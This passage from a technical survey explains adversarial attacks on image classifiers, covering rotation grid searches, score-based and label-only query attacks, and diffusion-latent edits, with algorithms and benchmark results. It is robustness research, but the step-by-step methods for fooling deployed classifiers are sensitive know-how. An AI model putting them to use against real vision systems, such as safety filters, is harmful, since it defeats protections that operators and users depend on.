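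Eight of the eleven attacks in the table, which does not cover the whole field, follow a gradient. SemanticAdv and ColorFool, which search at random, have two settings for the picture or for each region, while every attack with dozens of settings or more follows a gradient. In the experiment with ACE's colour curve, extra settings helped the gradient search and hurt the random one, which gives one reason for this pattern. The numbers are for a picture of 224 by 224 pixels.

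| Attack | Property | Settings | What keeps the picture natural | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | Hue and saturation | 2 | Same shift everywhere; saturation range grows slowly | Random |
| ColorFool | Colour of regions | 2 per region | People unchanged; limited ranges for sky, water and vegetation | Random |
| ReColorAdv | Colour | 49,152 | Limit on each colour; smoothness penalty | Gradient |
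| ACE | Colour | 64 per channel | Penalty for leaving the unchanged curve | Gradient |
| cAdv | Colour | Up to 150,528 | Fixed colourisation network; hints from the original | Gradient |
| tAdv | Texture | 150,528 | Similar source picture; few steps | Gradient |
| EdgeFool | Fine detail | About 32,000 | Imitation of a smoothing filter; original colours | Gradient |
| FilterFool | Tone or detail | Weights of a network | Imitation of a chosen photo filter | Gradient |
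| StAdv | Shape | 100,352 | Smoothness penalty | Gradient |
| ADef | Shape | 100,352 | Smoothing; small displacements | Gradient |
| Rotation and translation | Angle and position | 3 | Limits on angle and distance | Either |

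## Searching without gradients

An attacker can look for a harmful rotation or shift with or without a gradient, so these transformations offer a direct test of what the gradient contributes. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, ran this test on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction and shifts of up to about 10% of the picture's size, which is 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 pixels on their ImageNet pictures. They compared three ways of choosing the angle and the two shift distances:

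- The gradient attack starts from a random rotation and shift, then takes 200 steps of projected gradient descent on the three settings.
- The grid search tries every combination of 31 angles, 5 horizontal shifts and 5 vertical shifts, 775 in all.
- The worst-of-ten attack draws ten random transformations and keeps the one on which the model does worst.

The table gives the remaining accuracy of networks with standard training under each search. A gradient step counts as two passes, one forward and one backward.

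| Search | Passes per image | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1 | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One random transformation | 1 | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| 200 gradient steps | 400 | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst of ten | 10 | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Full grid | 775 | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

Ten random transformations lowered accuracy more than 200 gradient steps did on all three datasets, using a fortieth as many passes through the network. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the gradient attack left accuracy about the same as a single random transformation did, so its 200 steps barely improved on their starting point. The gradient attack did not lower the accuracy of an ImageNet network trained on randomly rotated and shifted images. That network classified 66.0% of clean images correctly, 66.1% under the gradient attack and 32.9% under the grid search.

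Rotating a picture also cuts off its corners, which might account for some of the errors. Engstrom and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with a black border wide enough to keep the whole picture in view. The grid search still reduced accuracy to 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and 15.4% on ImageNet.

### Why the gradient steps got stuck

Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against the angle and the shift and found many local peaks, most of them low. On MNIST, the loss had fewer peaks but large flat regions, where the gradient is little help in choosing a direction. The angles that fooled a network often formed several separate ranges with harmless angles between them.

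Suppose the loss for one picture rises to a low peak at 4 degrees, falls until 10 degrees, and rises again to a high peak at 14 degrees, where the model makes a mistake. Gradient steps that start between 0 and 10 degrees climb to the low peak and stay there. A grid search with a point every 2 degrees tests 14 degrees and finds the mistake.

Pixel attacks can also stop at local peaks, but Mądry and colleagues found that the peaks PGD reached had similar losses, so it mattered little which one a run reached. The number of settings may explain part of the difference. A run with three settings stops when adjusting them no longer raises the loss, whereas a run with thousands of pixel values is more likely to have a direction that still raises it. The derivative for a rotation is also very local, because it depends on brightness differences between neighbouring pixels, while a 30-degree turn moves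 the outer parts of a CIFAR-10 picture by about 8 pixels.

Restarts would have helped the gradient attack. If an attacker starts a run from each of the ten random transformations and keeps the best image found along the way, the attack will do at least as well as the worst-of-ten attack. But ten runs need 4,000 passes, about five times as many as the full grid.

Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019), in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, also found grid search to be a stronger attack than the gradient method. They trained networks to resist rotations and shifts, then attacked them with both methods. One CIFAR-10 network had 91.8% accuracy on clean images, 89.9% under the gradient attack and 69.7% under the grid search. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the corresponding figures were 96.1%, 95.5%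 and 87.3%. This confirmation may be weaker than it looks, because the paper specifies five gradient steps of 0.3 degrees each for training, and an attack with the same settings could turn a picture by only 1.5 degrees from its random starting point.

Yang and colleagues also checked whether 775 points were enough. A grid of 7,500 points lowered accuracy by at most another 2.5 percentage points on the networks they tested, so the coarser grid had already found most of the mistakes. Gradient steps remained useful for training, where a full grid search would take too long. A CIFAR-10 network trained on transformations from gradient steps kept 78.9% accuracy under the grid search, compared with about 77.5% for the best network trained on the worst of ten random transformations.

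### Networks trained to resist pixel attacks

Adversarial training with an L-infinity budget did not protect networks against rotations and shifts. On CIFAR-10, the grid search reduced accuracy to 6.0% for the adversarially trained network and 2.8% for the standard one. On MNIST, the adversarially trained network did worse than the standard one, with 1.2% accuracy compared with 26.0%. Shifts caused most of its loss of accuracy, since a grid of shifts alone left it with 34.1%, compared with 89.8% for the standard network.

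The adversarially trained MNIST network was more fragile than the standard one, but the gradient attack made it look slightly safer, leaving it with 81.2% accuracy compared with 79.8% for the standard network.

Engstrom and colleagues conclude that robustness to pixel changes and robustness to rotations and shifts are largely separate properties. When they also applied a PGD perturbation to the rotated and shifted images, the total drop in accuracy was roughly the sum of the drops from the two attacks.

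### Counting the possibilities

A grid with $k$ values for each of $n$ settings has $k^n$ points. Three settings with 20 values each give 8,000 combinations, which a computer can test quickly. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and even if each value can only rise or fall by the full budget, there are $2^{3072}$ combinations, a number with 925 digits.

An attacker who guesses at random doesn't have to test every combination. What matters is the share $q$ of the allowed changes that fool the model, because $k$ independent tries find at least one of them with probability

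$$1-(1-q)^k$$

If a fifth of the allowed transformations fool the model, ten random tries will find at least one that does with probability 0.89. If only one in a hundred does, the probability is about 0.10 with ten tries but above 0.999 with 775. The success of ColorFool's random trials also depends on this fraction and the number of tries.

The share of transformations that cause an error varies greatly between pictures. On MNIST, about a tenth of the digits that were classified correctly before transformation were misclassified at a fifth or more of the grid points. The CIFAR-10 results vary in the same way. Accuracy was 60.9% under a single random transformation. If every picture had the same chance of being classified correctly each time, only $0.609^{10}$, or 0.7%, would be classified correctly under all ten of ten random transformations. The actual figure was 20.1%, because some pictures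 fail under many transformations and others under very few.

Too few faint pixel changes fool a model for an attacker to find one by guessing. In the earlier linear model with 3,072 inputs, the effect of a perturbation with random signs would have to be more than 17 standard deviations from the average to reverse a typical classification. An attacker without the gradient therefore has to use the result of each query to choose the next.

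### Estimating the gradient from scores

If the model returns a score for each class, the attacker can compute the loss and see whether a change to the input raised it. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* divides attacks that use these scores into gradient estimation and random search.

 

The direct way to estimate a gradient is to change one pixel value slightly, query the model, and repeat this for every value. For a CIFAR-10 picture this takes more than 3,000 queries per step. The natural evolution strategy (NES) instead nudges all the values at once in random directions and averages the nudges, weighting each by the loss it produced:

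$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{N\sigma}\sum_{n=1}^{N} L\big(f(x+\sigma\xi_n),\,y\big)\,\xi_n$$

Here $\xi_n$ is a random nudge, $\sigma$ is its size and $N$ is the number of nudges. Suppose a picture has two pixel values, and the derivatives of the loss with respect to them are 0.003 and −0.004. The nudges (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) change the loss by −0.001, 0.007, −0.007 and 0.001. Multiplying each nudge by its change in loss and averaging gives (0.003, −0.004), which is the gradient.

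With 3,072 values and only 50 nudges, the estimate is much rougher. Even if the loss is exactly linear over such short distances, the typical cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is at best about 0.13, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The attack can still work, because a step only has to point in a direction that increases the loss somewhat.

In *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies*, Roith, Bungert and Wacker (2025) measured how many queries this takes. They used 50 nudges per step and an L-infinity budget of 0.05, about 13 brightness steps. Targeted attacks on a CIFAR-10 network always succeeded and took 1,823 queries on average. For ImageNet, they reduced the number of settings by searching for a low-resolution perturbation and enlarging it to the size of the picture. Depending on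 the network, untargeted attacks then took 729 to 1,388 queries on average, and targeted attacks took 4,662 to 10,164.

They also tested consensus-based optimisation, in which a group of candidate perturbations moves, with some randomness, towards an average weighted towards the most successful ones. It needed only 140 to 417 queries for the untargeted ImageNet attacks, but for targeted attacks on Inception v3 it needed more queries than NES and failed more often.

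One-pixel attacks also have few settings, two for the pixel's position and three for its colour, which can change by any amount. NES changed the prediction for only 2.5% of ImageNet pictures on Inception v3, compared with 7.5% for consensus-based optimisation and 7.1% for differential evolution, which combines and selects candidates without following a gradient. The attack rounds the position to a whole pixel, so a tiny nudge usually leaves the pixel where it was and gives no information about better positions. Roith and colleagues note that if each colour channel can change in only two ways, a 224-by-224 picture has $2^3 \times 224^2$, or 401,408, possible one-pixel changes, and any search that needs more queries than that is worse than trying them all.

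### Random search over pixels

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, dispensed with gradient estimates. Their L-infinity attack covers the picture with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each of which raises or lowers a colour channel by the full budget. It then repeats the following steps:

1. Choose a square at a random position.
2. For each colour channel, choose at random whether to raise or lower the whole square by the full budget.
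3. Query the model, and keep the change only if it reduces the correct class's lead over the strongest wrong class.

The squares start at 5% of the picture's area, about 50 by 50 pixels on ImageNet, and shrink on a fixed schedule. Each value normally sits at one end of its permitted range, as it does after an FGSM step, so the attack searches the same set of combinations that is too large for a grid search. It succeeds because it keeps each improvement and because its guesses suit the networks it attacks.

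Those networks are convolutional, so their early layers slide small square filters across the picture. A square change completely covers more filter positions than any other shape of the same area. With 3-by-3 filters, a 6-by-6 square covers 16 positions, a 4-by-9 rectangle covers 14, and 36 scattered pixels usually cover none. On ResNet-50, the attack took an average of 73 queries with squares, 93 with rectangles, and 401 with scattered pixels and an independent sign for each value. On VGG-16, the median was one query, so the stripes alone fooled the network on at least half of the pictures where the attack succeeded.

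*Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach, 2026) gives more recent figures. It compares Square Attack with SimBA, which adds or subtracts one random direction at a time, and with the paper's own attack, RIBA. For each picture, RIBA trains a small network on the queries made so far to predict how well a perturbation will work. It then follows that network's gradient, rather than the target's, to improve its next guess. The table gives the average number of queries for successful attacks, with the median in brackets.

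| Attack | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Inception v3, ImageNet | ViT-B/16, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA | 233 (116) | 1,567 (1,021) | 1,154 (690) |
| Square Attack | 147 (67) | 221 (31) | 204 (102) |
| RIBA | 107 (50) | 239 (66) | 311 (79) |

ViT-B/16 is a transformer, which does not rely on sliding filters. Krone and colleagues suggest that the stripes work less well against it, which would explain why Square Attack's median is higher on ViT-B/16 than on Inception v3.

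Random search can also succeed where the gradient is a poor guide. Andriushchenko and colleagues used L2 perturbations of size up to 2 to attack an MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained against L-infinity perturbations. PGD with 100 restarts left 59.8% accuracy, while Square Attack left 16.7%. Estimating the gradient from scores did not help, as an attack that did so left 80.1%. Against L-infinity perturbations, Square Attack left 88.3%, slightly less than the 89.3% that Mądry and colleagues reached with up to 2,000 gradients, but it was allowed up to a million queries per picture.

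### Using labels alone

Many services return only a label. Far from the decision boundary, a small change to the picture leaves the label as it was, so the attacker learns nothing about whether the change helped. Label-only attacks therefore work at the boundary, where a small nudge can change the answer:

1. Start from a picture that the model already gets wrong, such as the original with heavy noise.
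2. Search along the line between this picture and the original for the point where the label changes, halving the interval with each query.
3. Nudge that point in many random directions, and record which nudges produce a wrong label.
4. Average the nudges, counting those that keep the correct label as negative. The result estimates the direction that leads most directly across the boundary.
5. Use this direction to find a boundary point closer to the original, and repeat from step 3.

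HopSkipJump (HSJA) follows this pattern. CGBA uses the same kind of estimate but searches along a semicircle, which is sure to meet the boundary even where the boundary curves sharply. Sign-OPT estimates how the distance to the boundary changes with the search direction.

These attacks start from an input the model already misclassifies and use their queries to shrink the perturbation. In *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Khine, Li and colleagues (2026) ran them as baselines for their method, which searches the latents of an autoencoder. The table shows the average L2 norm of the perturbation after untargeted attacks on an ImageNet ResNet-50, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

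| Queries | Sign-OPT | HopSkipJump | CGBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40.0 | 29.0 | 23.0 |
| 2,500 | 20.0 | 15.4 | 18.2 |
| 5,000 | 10.0 | 8.6 | 13.9 |
| 10,000 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 9.5 |

A norm of 29.0 is equivalent to changing every pixel value by about 19 brightness steps, and a norm of 4.7 to changing each by about 3. Carlini and Wagner's gradient attack reached an average norm of 0.32 on a different ImageNet network, so the label-only perturbations after 10,000 queries had roughly 15 times the norm. Targeted attacks were harder, and HopSkipJump's perturbations still had a norm of 21.6 after 10,000 queries.

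Label-only attacks need more queries largely because they lack the model's scores. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) states that the strongest score-based attacks need dozens of queries, while label-only attacks need thousands. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) also treats score-based attacks as generally stronger.

### When the gradient is worth having

Gradients help an attacker most when there are many settings to vary. A rotation and shift has only three, so an attacker without the model's weights can measure the whole gradient with three extra queries, and having the weights makes little difference. The attacker also learns more from a few hundred tries spread over the full range than from the slope at one point. For changes to the individual pixels of a 224-by-224 colour picture, measuring the gradient takes 150,528 extra queries, while an attacker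 with the weights needs only one backward pass.

Random search narrows this advantage on undefended networks, where about a hundred well-chosen queries can replace a few gradient steps. It needs more queries when successful perturbations are rare. Krone and colleagues tested attacks on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network using 100 pictures. FGSM fooled the network on 13 of them, using one gradient per picture. RIBA fooled it on 18, as many as PGD, but needed an average of 1,117 queries per success.

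Searches that ignored the gradient did better with three settings for rotations and shifts and with five for one-pixel changes, while gradient-based search did better with the 64 settings per channel of ACE's colour curve. These experiments don't show at how many settings a gradient starts to help. The shape of the loss also matters, since a smooth loss with three settings would have no low peaks where gradient steps could get stuck.

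## Editing images through a generative model

cAdv keeps its colours plausible by passing every candidate picture through a colourisation network. A generative model can do the same for a whole picture. It turns a latent into an image, and because it learned from real images, small changes to a latent usually give another realistic image. If $G$ is the generative model and $z$ is the latent of the original picture, the attack uses $T(x; p) = G(z+p)$ and looks for a change $p$ that makes the classifier err. An attacker with gradients can follow them back through $G$ to the latent.

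### Early attacks with GANs

Early versions used generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN trains a generator, which turns random numbers into images, against a second network that tries to tell those images from real ones. The word "adversarial" here refers to the contest between the two networks, not to adversarial examples. Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, used a GAN whose generator also takes a label, so it can draw a new 3 on request. Their attack picks a random latent $z^0$, then searches for a latent that minimises a weighted sum of three terms:

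- The target classifier's loss for the chosen wrong label.
- A penalty on latent values that move more than a small distance from $z^0$. Without it, the search might produce the same picture every time.
- The loss of a separate classifier for the intended label, which discourages the generator from drawing a digit that really belongs to the wrong class.

These pictures have no original, so they are adversarial examples only in the broad sense that Gilmer and colleagues use. They also have no guaranteed correct label, so Song and colleagues had five crowd workers label each one and took the majority vote.

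On MNIST, the GAN attack targeted a network with a mathematical certificate, which guarantees that changing each pixel by up to a tenth of the brightness range can fool the network on at most 5.8% of test images. The attack had a success rate of 88.8%. This does not contradict the certificate, which covers only small changes to existing pictures. The network mislabelled all the generated pictures by design, so the success rate is the share in which the workers saw the intended digit. For pictures of the digit 1, it was only 57.3%.

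The generator stays fixed during this attack, so a classifier can learn to handle the generator's images. *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019) reports that ordinary adversarial training quickly stopped the attack but did not stop a version that trains the generator against the classifier.

In *Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues edited existing photographs of faces. They used Fader Networks, which separate the fixed content of a face from a few adjustable attributes, such as eyeglasses, age or nose shape. The attack uses the gradient of Carlini and Wagner's loss to adjust only these attributes. The target was a classifier that labelled faces as male or female with 99.7% accuracy. Adjusting the nose alone cut its accuracy to 14%, and adjusting age, chubbiness and paleness together cut it to 1%. When the same attributes were set randomly,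 the worst of ten settings reduced accuracy only to 90% and 81%, respectively.

Engstrom and colleagues found the opposite for rotations and shifts, although both attacks adjust only a few numbers. The loss may vary more smoothly with a facial attribute than with an angle. The published pseudocode also puts no limit on the attributes, so the gradient search may have moved them further than the random samples did. With five attributes of a different face editor, AttGAN, random sampling did better, lowering accuracy to 32.8%, compared with 70.4% for the gradient search.

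### How diffusion models work

Most recent latent attacks use diffusion models. During training, noise gradually drowns out a picture, and a network learns to estimate that noise. To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise, estimates the noise, removes part of it, and repeats. If $z_0$ is the clean picture and $\varepsilon$ is random noise, the noisy version at step $t$ is

$$z_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\; z_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;\varepsilon$$

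where $\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as $t$ increases. Stable Diffusion, the model behind most of these attacks, does not work on pixels. An autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress and restore pictures, first turns the picture into a much smaller code. A 256-by-256 colour picture has 196,608 values, and its code has 4,096. The model adds noise to the code and removes it again, then the decoder turns the clean code back into pixels. A written prompt steers the process. The early denoising steps settle what the picture shows, and the later ones fill in the details.

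An attacker can therefore change the picture's clean code, the noise from which the model produces it, or one of the stages in between.

### Finding the noise behind a photograph

Adversarial Content Attack, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2023, changes the starting noise. It first finds noise from which Stable Diffusion will reproduce the given photograph. This is possible with DDIM, a sampling method that adds no new randomness between steps, so the same noise and prompt always lead to the same picture. The attack uses a captioning model to write a prompt describing the photograph, then runs the 50 denoising steps backwards, from the photograph to noise.

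Running backwards introduces a small error at each step, and the way Stable Diffusion follows prompts makes the errors larger. At every step, the model estimates the noise once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt, then exaggerates the difference:

$$\tilde\varepsilon = w\,\varepsilon_{\text{prompt}} + (1-w)\,\varepsilon_{\text{empty}}$$

The usual weight of $w = 7.5$ turns an error of 0.01 in the estimate made with the prompt into an error of 0.075. After 50 steps, the picture may no longer match the photograph.

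To fix this, the attack runs backwards with $w = 1$, which doesn't exaggerate the prompt's effect, and records the latent at every step. It then runs forwards with $w = 7.5$ and adjusts the empty prompt's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it, to bring each step's latent close to the recorded one. Each of the 50 steps gets its own embedding and ten rounds of adjustment. The reconstructions are good enough that classifiers mislabel them 7.4% of the time, compared with 6.8% for the originals.

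### The objective and its limit

The attack keeps the prompt and the adjusted embeddings fixed and adds a perturbation $\delta$ to the starting noise $z_T$. If $\Omega$ stands for all 50 denoising steps, it looks for

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le 0.1}\; L_{\text{ce}}\big(f(\bar z_0),\,y\big) - 0.1\,L_{\text{mse}}(\bar z_0, z_0), \qquad \bar z_0 = \Omega(z_T+\delta)$$

The cross-entropy term $L_{\text{ce}}$ rewards misclassification, and the mean squared error $L_{\text{mse}}$ penalises distance from the original picture. The formula leaves out the autoencoder for simplicity. The limit applies to the starting noise and has the same form as an L-infinity budget on pixels. Values in the noise typically lie within one or two units of zero, so a change of 0.1 to each is small. Such changes can still alter the finished picture considerably, because every denoising step builds on the one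 before.

### A constant in place of 50 derivatives

Every denoising step is differentiable, so the chain rule gives the gradient with respect to the starting noise:

$$\nabla_{z_T} L = \frac{\partial L}{\partial \bar z_0}\cdot\frac{\partial \bar z_0}{\partial z_1}\cdot\frac{\partial z_1}{\partial z_2}\cdots\frac{\partial z_{T-1}}{\partial z_T}$$

The first factor is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. Each of the others requires a backward pass through the noise-estimating network, which is far larger than most classifiers. Backpropagation also has to store the intermediate results of all 50 steps, and these do not fit in a GPU's memory.

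Chen and colleagues replace all the factors after the first with one number, an approximation they call the skip gradient. They rearrange the formula for adding noise to give the clean picture:

$$z_0 = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\,z_t - \sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha_t}{\alpha_t}}\;\varepsilon$$

If $\varepsilon$ is held fixed, the derivative of $z_0$ with respect to $z_t$ is $1/\sqrt{\alpha_t}$, which is about 14.58 at the noisiest step. The gradient for the starting noise is then about 14.58 times the gradient for the finished picture, so the attack needs no backward pass through the diffusion model.

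$\varepsilon$ is not actually fixed, because the network re-estimates it from $z_t$ at every step. Changing one value of the starting noise can therefore affect the whole picture, but the skip gradient accounts only for the effect on the value at the same position. The approximation works to the extent that raising a value in the noise tends to raise the matching value in the result. In practice it works fairly well, since the attack fools its own surrogate on roughly nine pictures in ten. Most older content-based attacks fool their surrogates more often, and the main advantage of this attack is that its pictures transfer better to other models.

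### The pixel update, applied to noise

The attack then takes ten steps of the following form, where $g_k$ is a running total of gradients and $\Pi$ clips every value of $\delta$ to between −0.1 and 0.1:

$$g_k = g_{k-1} + \frac{\nabla_{z_T} L}{\lVert \nabla_{z_T} L\rVert_1}, \qquad \delta_k = \Pi\big(\delta_{k-1} + 0.04\,\operatorname{sign}(g_k)\big)$$

This update adds momentum to BIM to help the adversarial examples transfer to other models. MI-FGSM uses the same update but applies it to pixels.

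The constant 14.58 has no effect on the result because the algorithm divides the gradient by its L1 norm. Suppose the gradient has two values, 0.003 and −0.001. Dividing by their L1 norm, 0.004, gives 0.75 and −0.25. Multiplying the gradient by 14.58 multiplies its norm by 14.58 too, so the division gives the same two numbers. The skip gradient's real contribution is to use the picture's gradient as if it were the gradient for the noise.

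### Running time

Chen and colleagues timed the attacks on an Nvidia A100, a graphics processor for data centres, with a small network as the surrogate.

| Attack | Seconds per image |
|---|---|
| ADef | 0.41 |
| ReColorAdv | 3.86 |
| tAdv | 4.88 |
| ACE | 6.64 |
| SemanticAdv | 8.80 |
| Natural Color Fool | 10.45 |
| ColorFool | 12.18 |
| cAdv | 18.67 |
| Adversarial Content Attack | 125.33 |

Finding the starting noise took 60 seconds and changing it took 65. The skip gradient removes the backward passes through the diffusion model, but the forward passes remain because the attack needs the finished image to compute a gradient. Ten updates and a final run take 550 denoising steps. Chen and colleagues estimate that faster diffusion models, which need a twentieth as many steps, could reduce the total time to about 6 seconds.

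### Exact gradients without the memory

In *IDATA*, Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026) present an attack that makes the true derivative practical to compute. It uses a form of diffusion in which every step can be reversed exactly, so backpropagation can recompute each intermediate result when needed instead of storing it in memory.

The method keeps two copies of the latent and updates them in turn, each with a noise estimate computed from the other. A toy version shows why this is reversible. Starting from the pair (1, 2), adding the square of the second number to the first gives (5, 2), and adding the square of the new first number to the second gives (5, 27). Subtracting 5² from 27 recovers the 2, and subtracting 2² from 5 then recovers the 1. Any function could replace the squaring, including a large neural network, because undoing a step only requires computing the function again.

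IDATA changes the latent at step 20 of 50, where the picture is only partly noise. It splits the latent into coarse structure and fine detail and changes only the coarse part. The update is again the sign step with momentum, repeated 20 times. The loss also penalizes LPIPS, which measures how different two pictures are by comparing the features a neural network extracts from them.

Pan and colleagues tested the two additions separately. Reversible diffusion cut peak memory from 37.9 to 13.1 gigabytes and barely changed the average success rate on other models, which went from 67.1% to 67.3%. The restriction to coarse structure lowered that rate from 67.3% to 65.0% in this test, although Pan and colleagues describe it as an aid to transfer. It also made the changes to the image less visible, reducing LPIPS from 0.159 to 0.138.

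They also compared IDATA with Adversarial Content Attack on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. The table shows the average success rate on ten models other than the surrogate.

| Surrogate | IDATA | Adversarial Content Attack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 62.7% | 60.5% |
| Inception v3 | 43.0% | 41.8% |
| Swin-B | 65.0% | 64.2% |
| Mixer-B | 56.6% | 55.2% |

IDATA leads by at most about 2 points, but it changes the appearance of images much less. Its LPIPS stays below 0.14, while that of Adversarial Content Attack is between 0.37 and 0.39. Part of this gap arises because IDATA minimises LPIPS directly and the older attack does not. The exact derivative is thus less of an advantage than one might expect, but the attacks differ in several other ways, so the comparison does not isolate its effect.

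### Generating a picture from an instruction

In *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) start without a photograph, as Song and colleagues did, but use a written instruction instead of a class label. The attack must produce an image that fits the instruction and that the classifier gets wrong.

They argue that both ways of computing the gradient have a weakness. An exact gradient through the whole denoising process takes a lot of computation and can exploit flaws in the diffusion model. The search may then make the generator draw something that doesn't match the instruction, in which case the classifier has made no mistake. Using the finished picture's gradient in place of the latent's avoids this, but its direction can change from one denoising step to the next, so later steps may undo what earlier ones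 achieved.

As a compromise, the attack estimates the finished image at each step by running the remaining denoising in one to four large steps. It computes the classifier's loss on this rough estimate and backpropagates through those few steps to change the current latent. Then it takes one normal denoising step and repeats the procedure.

Two more devices control the result:

- The attack runs an ordinary denoising process alongside the adversarial one and keeps the L2 distance between them below a limit, so the picture cannot drift far from what the instruction would normally produce.
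- A mask applies the instruction to only part of the picture, leaving the background freer to vary. A diffusion model asked for a single object tends to draw a plain background, which gives the attack little to work with.

To save computation, the attack usually stops adjusting a step once the estimated chance of failure falls below 10%. Hu and colleagues report that their pictures transfer better than those of earlier methods. They also extend the method to three-dimensional objects. A generator builds the object, a differentiable renderer draws it from random camera positions, and the gradient runs back through the renderer to the object's latent. They say this is the first method to generate adversarial 3D objects from text without a reference object.

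### Changing the autoencoder's code

Another way to avoid the 50 derivatives is to leave out the denoising. *Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, 2026) uses only Stable Diffusion's autoencoder. It encodes the photograph, adjusts the code with 150 steps of the Adam optimiser, and decodes the result. The gradient passes through the decoder alone, so the attack can compute it exactly.

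At each step, the attack averages the loss over four randomly resized and cropped versions of the picture, because a change that works at only one size may fail on another model. Every ten steps, it slightly blurs the change to the code to remove small artefacts. A penalty discourages pixel changes of more than 16 brightness levels.

The average success rates were 89.9% with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, 92.4% with ResNet-152 and 98.4% with VGG-16. These averages include the surrogate itself. Without it, they are about 89%, 91% and 98%.

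The penalty does not keep changes within the nominal limit. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the average difference between the altered and original pictures corresponds to a typical change of about 20 brightness steps per value, so some values must exceed the limit of 16. With VGG-16, which gave the highest success rate, the typical change is about 29. Part of this difference comes from encoding and decoding, which change a photograph's values by about 13 steps even without an attack. Changing the nominal limit from 4 to 32 hardly affected the success rate.

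Although these pictures were edited through a generative model, eight viewers in a small study judged only 19.0% of them to be originals, compared with 91.5% of clean photographs. The share was 19.2% for GI-FGSM, a pixel attack, and 57.0% for DiffAttack, an earlier attack that changes latents during denoising. However, DiffAttack transferred much less well. The blurring involves the same trade-off, as removing it raised the average success rate with ResNet-50 from 89.9% to 98.2% but made the pictures differ more from the originals.

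Skipping the denoising also saves time. On a V100, an older graphics processor than the A100, the attack took 38.1 seconds per image, compared with 68.4 seconds for DiffAttack and 0.53 seconds for GI-FGSM.

### Searching latents with the model's scores

All the attacks so far need gradients from the target or a surrogate. The 2026 study by Chen and colleagues moved six query-based searches from pixels to latents, and its attack needs only the target's probabilities. The attack inverts the photograph over the last 5 of 20 denoising steps, so the picture is never more than partly noise. It then searches for a harmful change to the latent before the first of these steps and after each of the five, using up to 60 or 120 queries each time, or 360 or 720 per image. Each search can change a latent value by at most 0.1, as in Adversarial Content Attack.

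The table shows the average accuracy of eleven ImageNet classifiers, which was 89.4% on clean pictures.

| Search | Up to 360 queries | Up to 720 queries |
|---|---|---|
| ZOsignSGD | 21.3% | 12.1% |
| NES | 24.2% | 12.6% |
| SignHunter | 22.5% | 14.3% |
| Bandits | 26.6% | 16.7% |
| Square Attack | 37.7% | 24.1% |
| SimBA | 79.6% | 70.8% |

ZOsignSGD and NES both estimate the gradient from random perturbations. Both beat Square Attack here, although Square Attack is among the most efficient methods for searching over pixels. A likely reason is that a square change to a latent passes through the remaining denoising steps and the decoder before reaching the classifier, and may lose the shape that suits convolutional filters. SimBA changes one latent value at a time, which is too slow for so few queries.

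The best transfer attack in the study reduced the target model's accuracy to 17.7%, and Adversarial Content Attack reduced it to 38.6%. These attacks had no access to the target, so the gap between them and the query-based attack reflects its several hundred queries as well as the quality of its search.

Chen and colleagues also tried changing the prompt. In one version, the diffusion model steers the picture towards whichever wrong class the target model currently ranks highest. This cut accuracy from 12.1% to 6.1% with ZOsignSGD, but it can add features of the other class to the picture. The FID score, which measures how much a set of pictures differs statistically from a reference set, worsened from 59.6 to 67.4, compared with 57.8 for clean pictures.

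A gentler version searches for a small change to the original prompt's embedding. With 60 queries per latent search, it cut accuracy from 21.3% to 15.4% and raised FID only from 59.4 to 60.1. However, the prompt search brings the total to as many as 665 queries, and using a similar number on the latent alone lowered accuracy further, to 12.1%. For SignHunter, Square Attack and SimBA, dividing the queries between the latent and the prompt worked better than using them all on the latent.

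### Searching latents with labels alone

If the target returns only a label, an attacker can follow the decision boundary in the latent space. The same study adapted Latent-HSJA, a version of HopSkipJump for latents, and tested it on ResNet-50. The model's accuracy was 37.9% after 360 queries and 45.2% after 7,200, so the attack became less successful with more queries. The search moves the image closer to the original along the boundary, and rounding the pixel values to whole numbers when saving the file can then push it back to the side where the model classifies it correctly. ZOsignSGD, which uses the model's output probabilities, reduced accuracy to 10.3% after 720 queries.

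Latent Geometric Chords, the method of Khine and colleagues, also searches along the boundary with labels alone, but it changes how the latent produces a picture. An autoencoder loses some detail even when nobody alters the code. The method therefore decodes both the original code $z_s$ and the altered code $z$, and adds only the difference to the photograph:

$$x' = x + G(z) - G(z_s)$$

Suppose a pixel's value is 100, and the decoder returns 96 for the original code and 99 for the altered one. Using the decoded picture directly would give 99, which combines the attack's change of +3 with a reconstruction error of −4. The formula gives 100 + 3 = 103. If the attack doesn't change the code, the photograph is unchanged.

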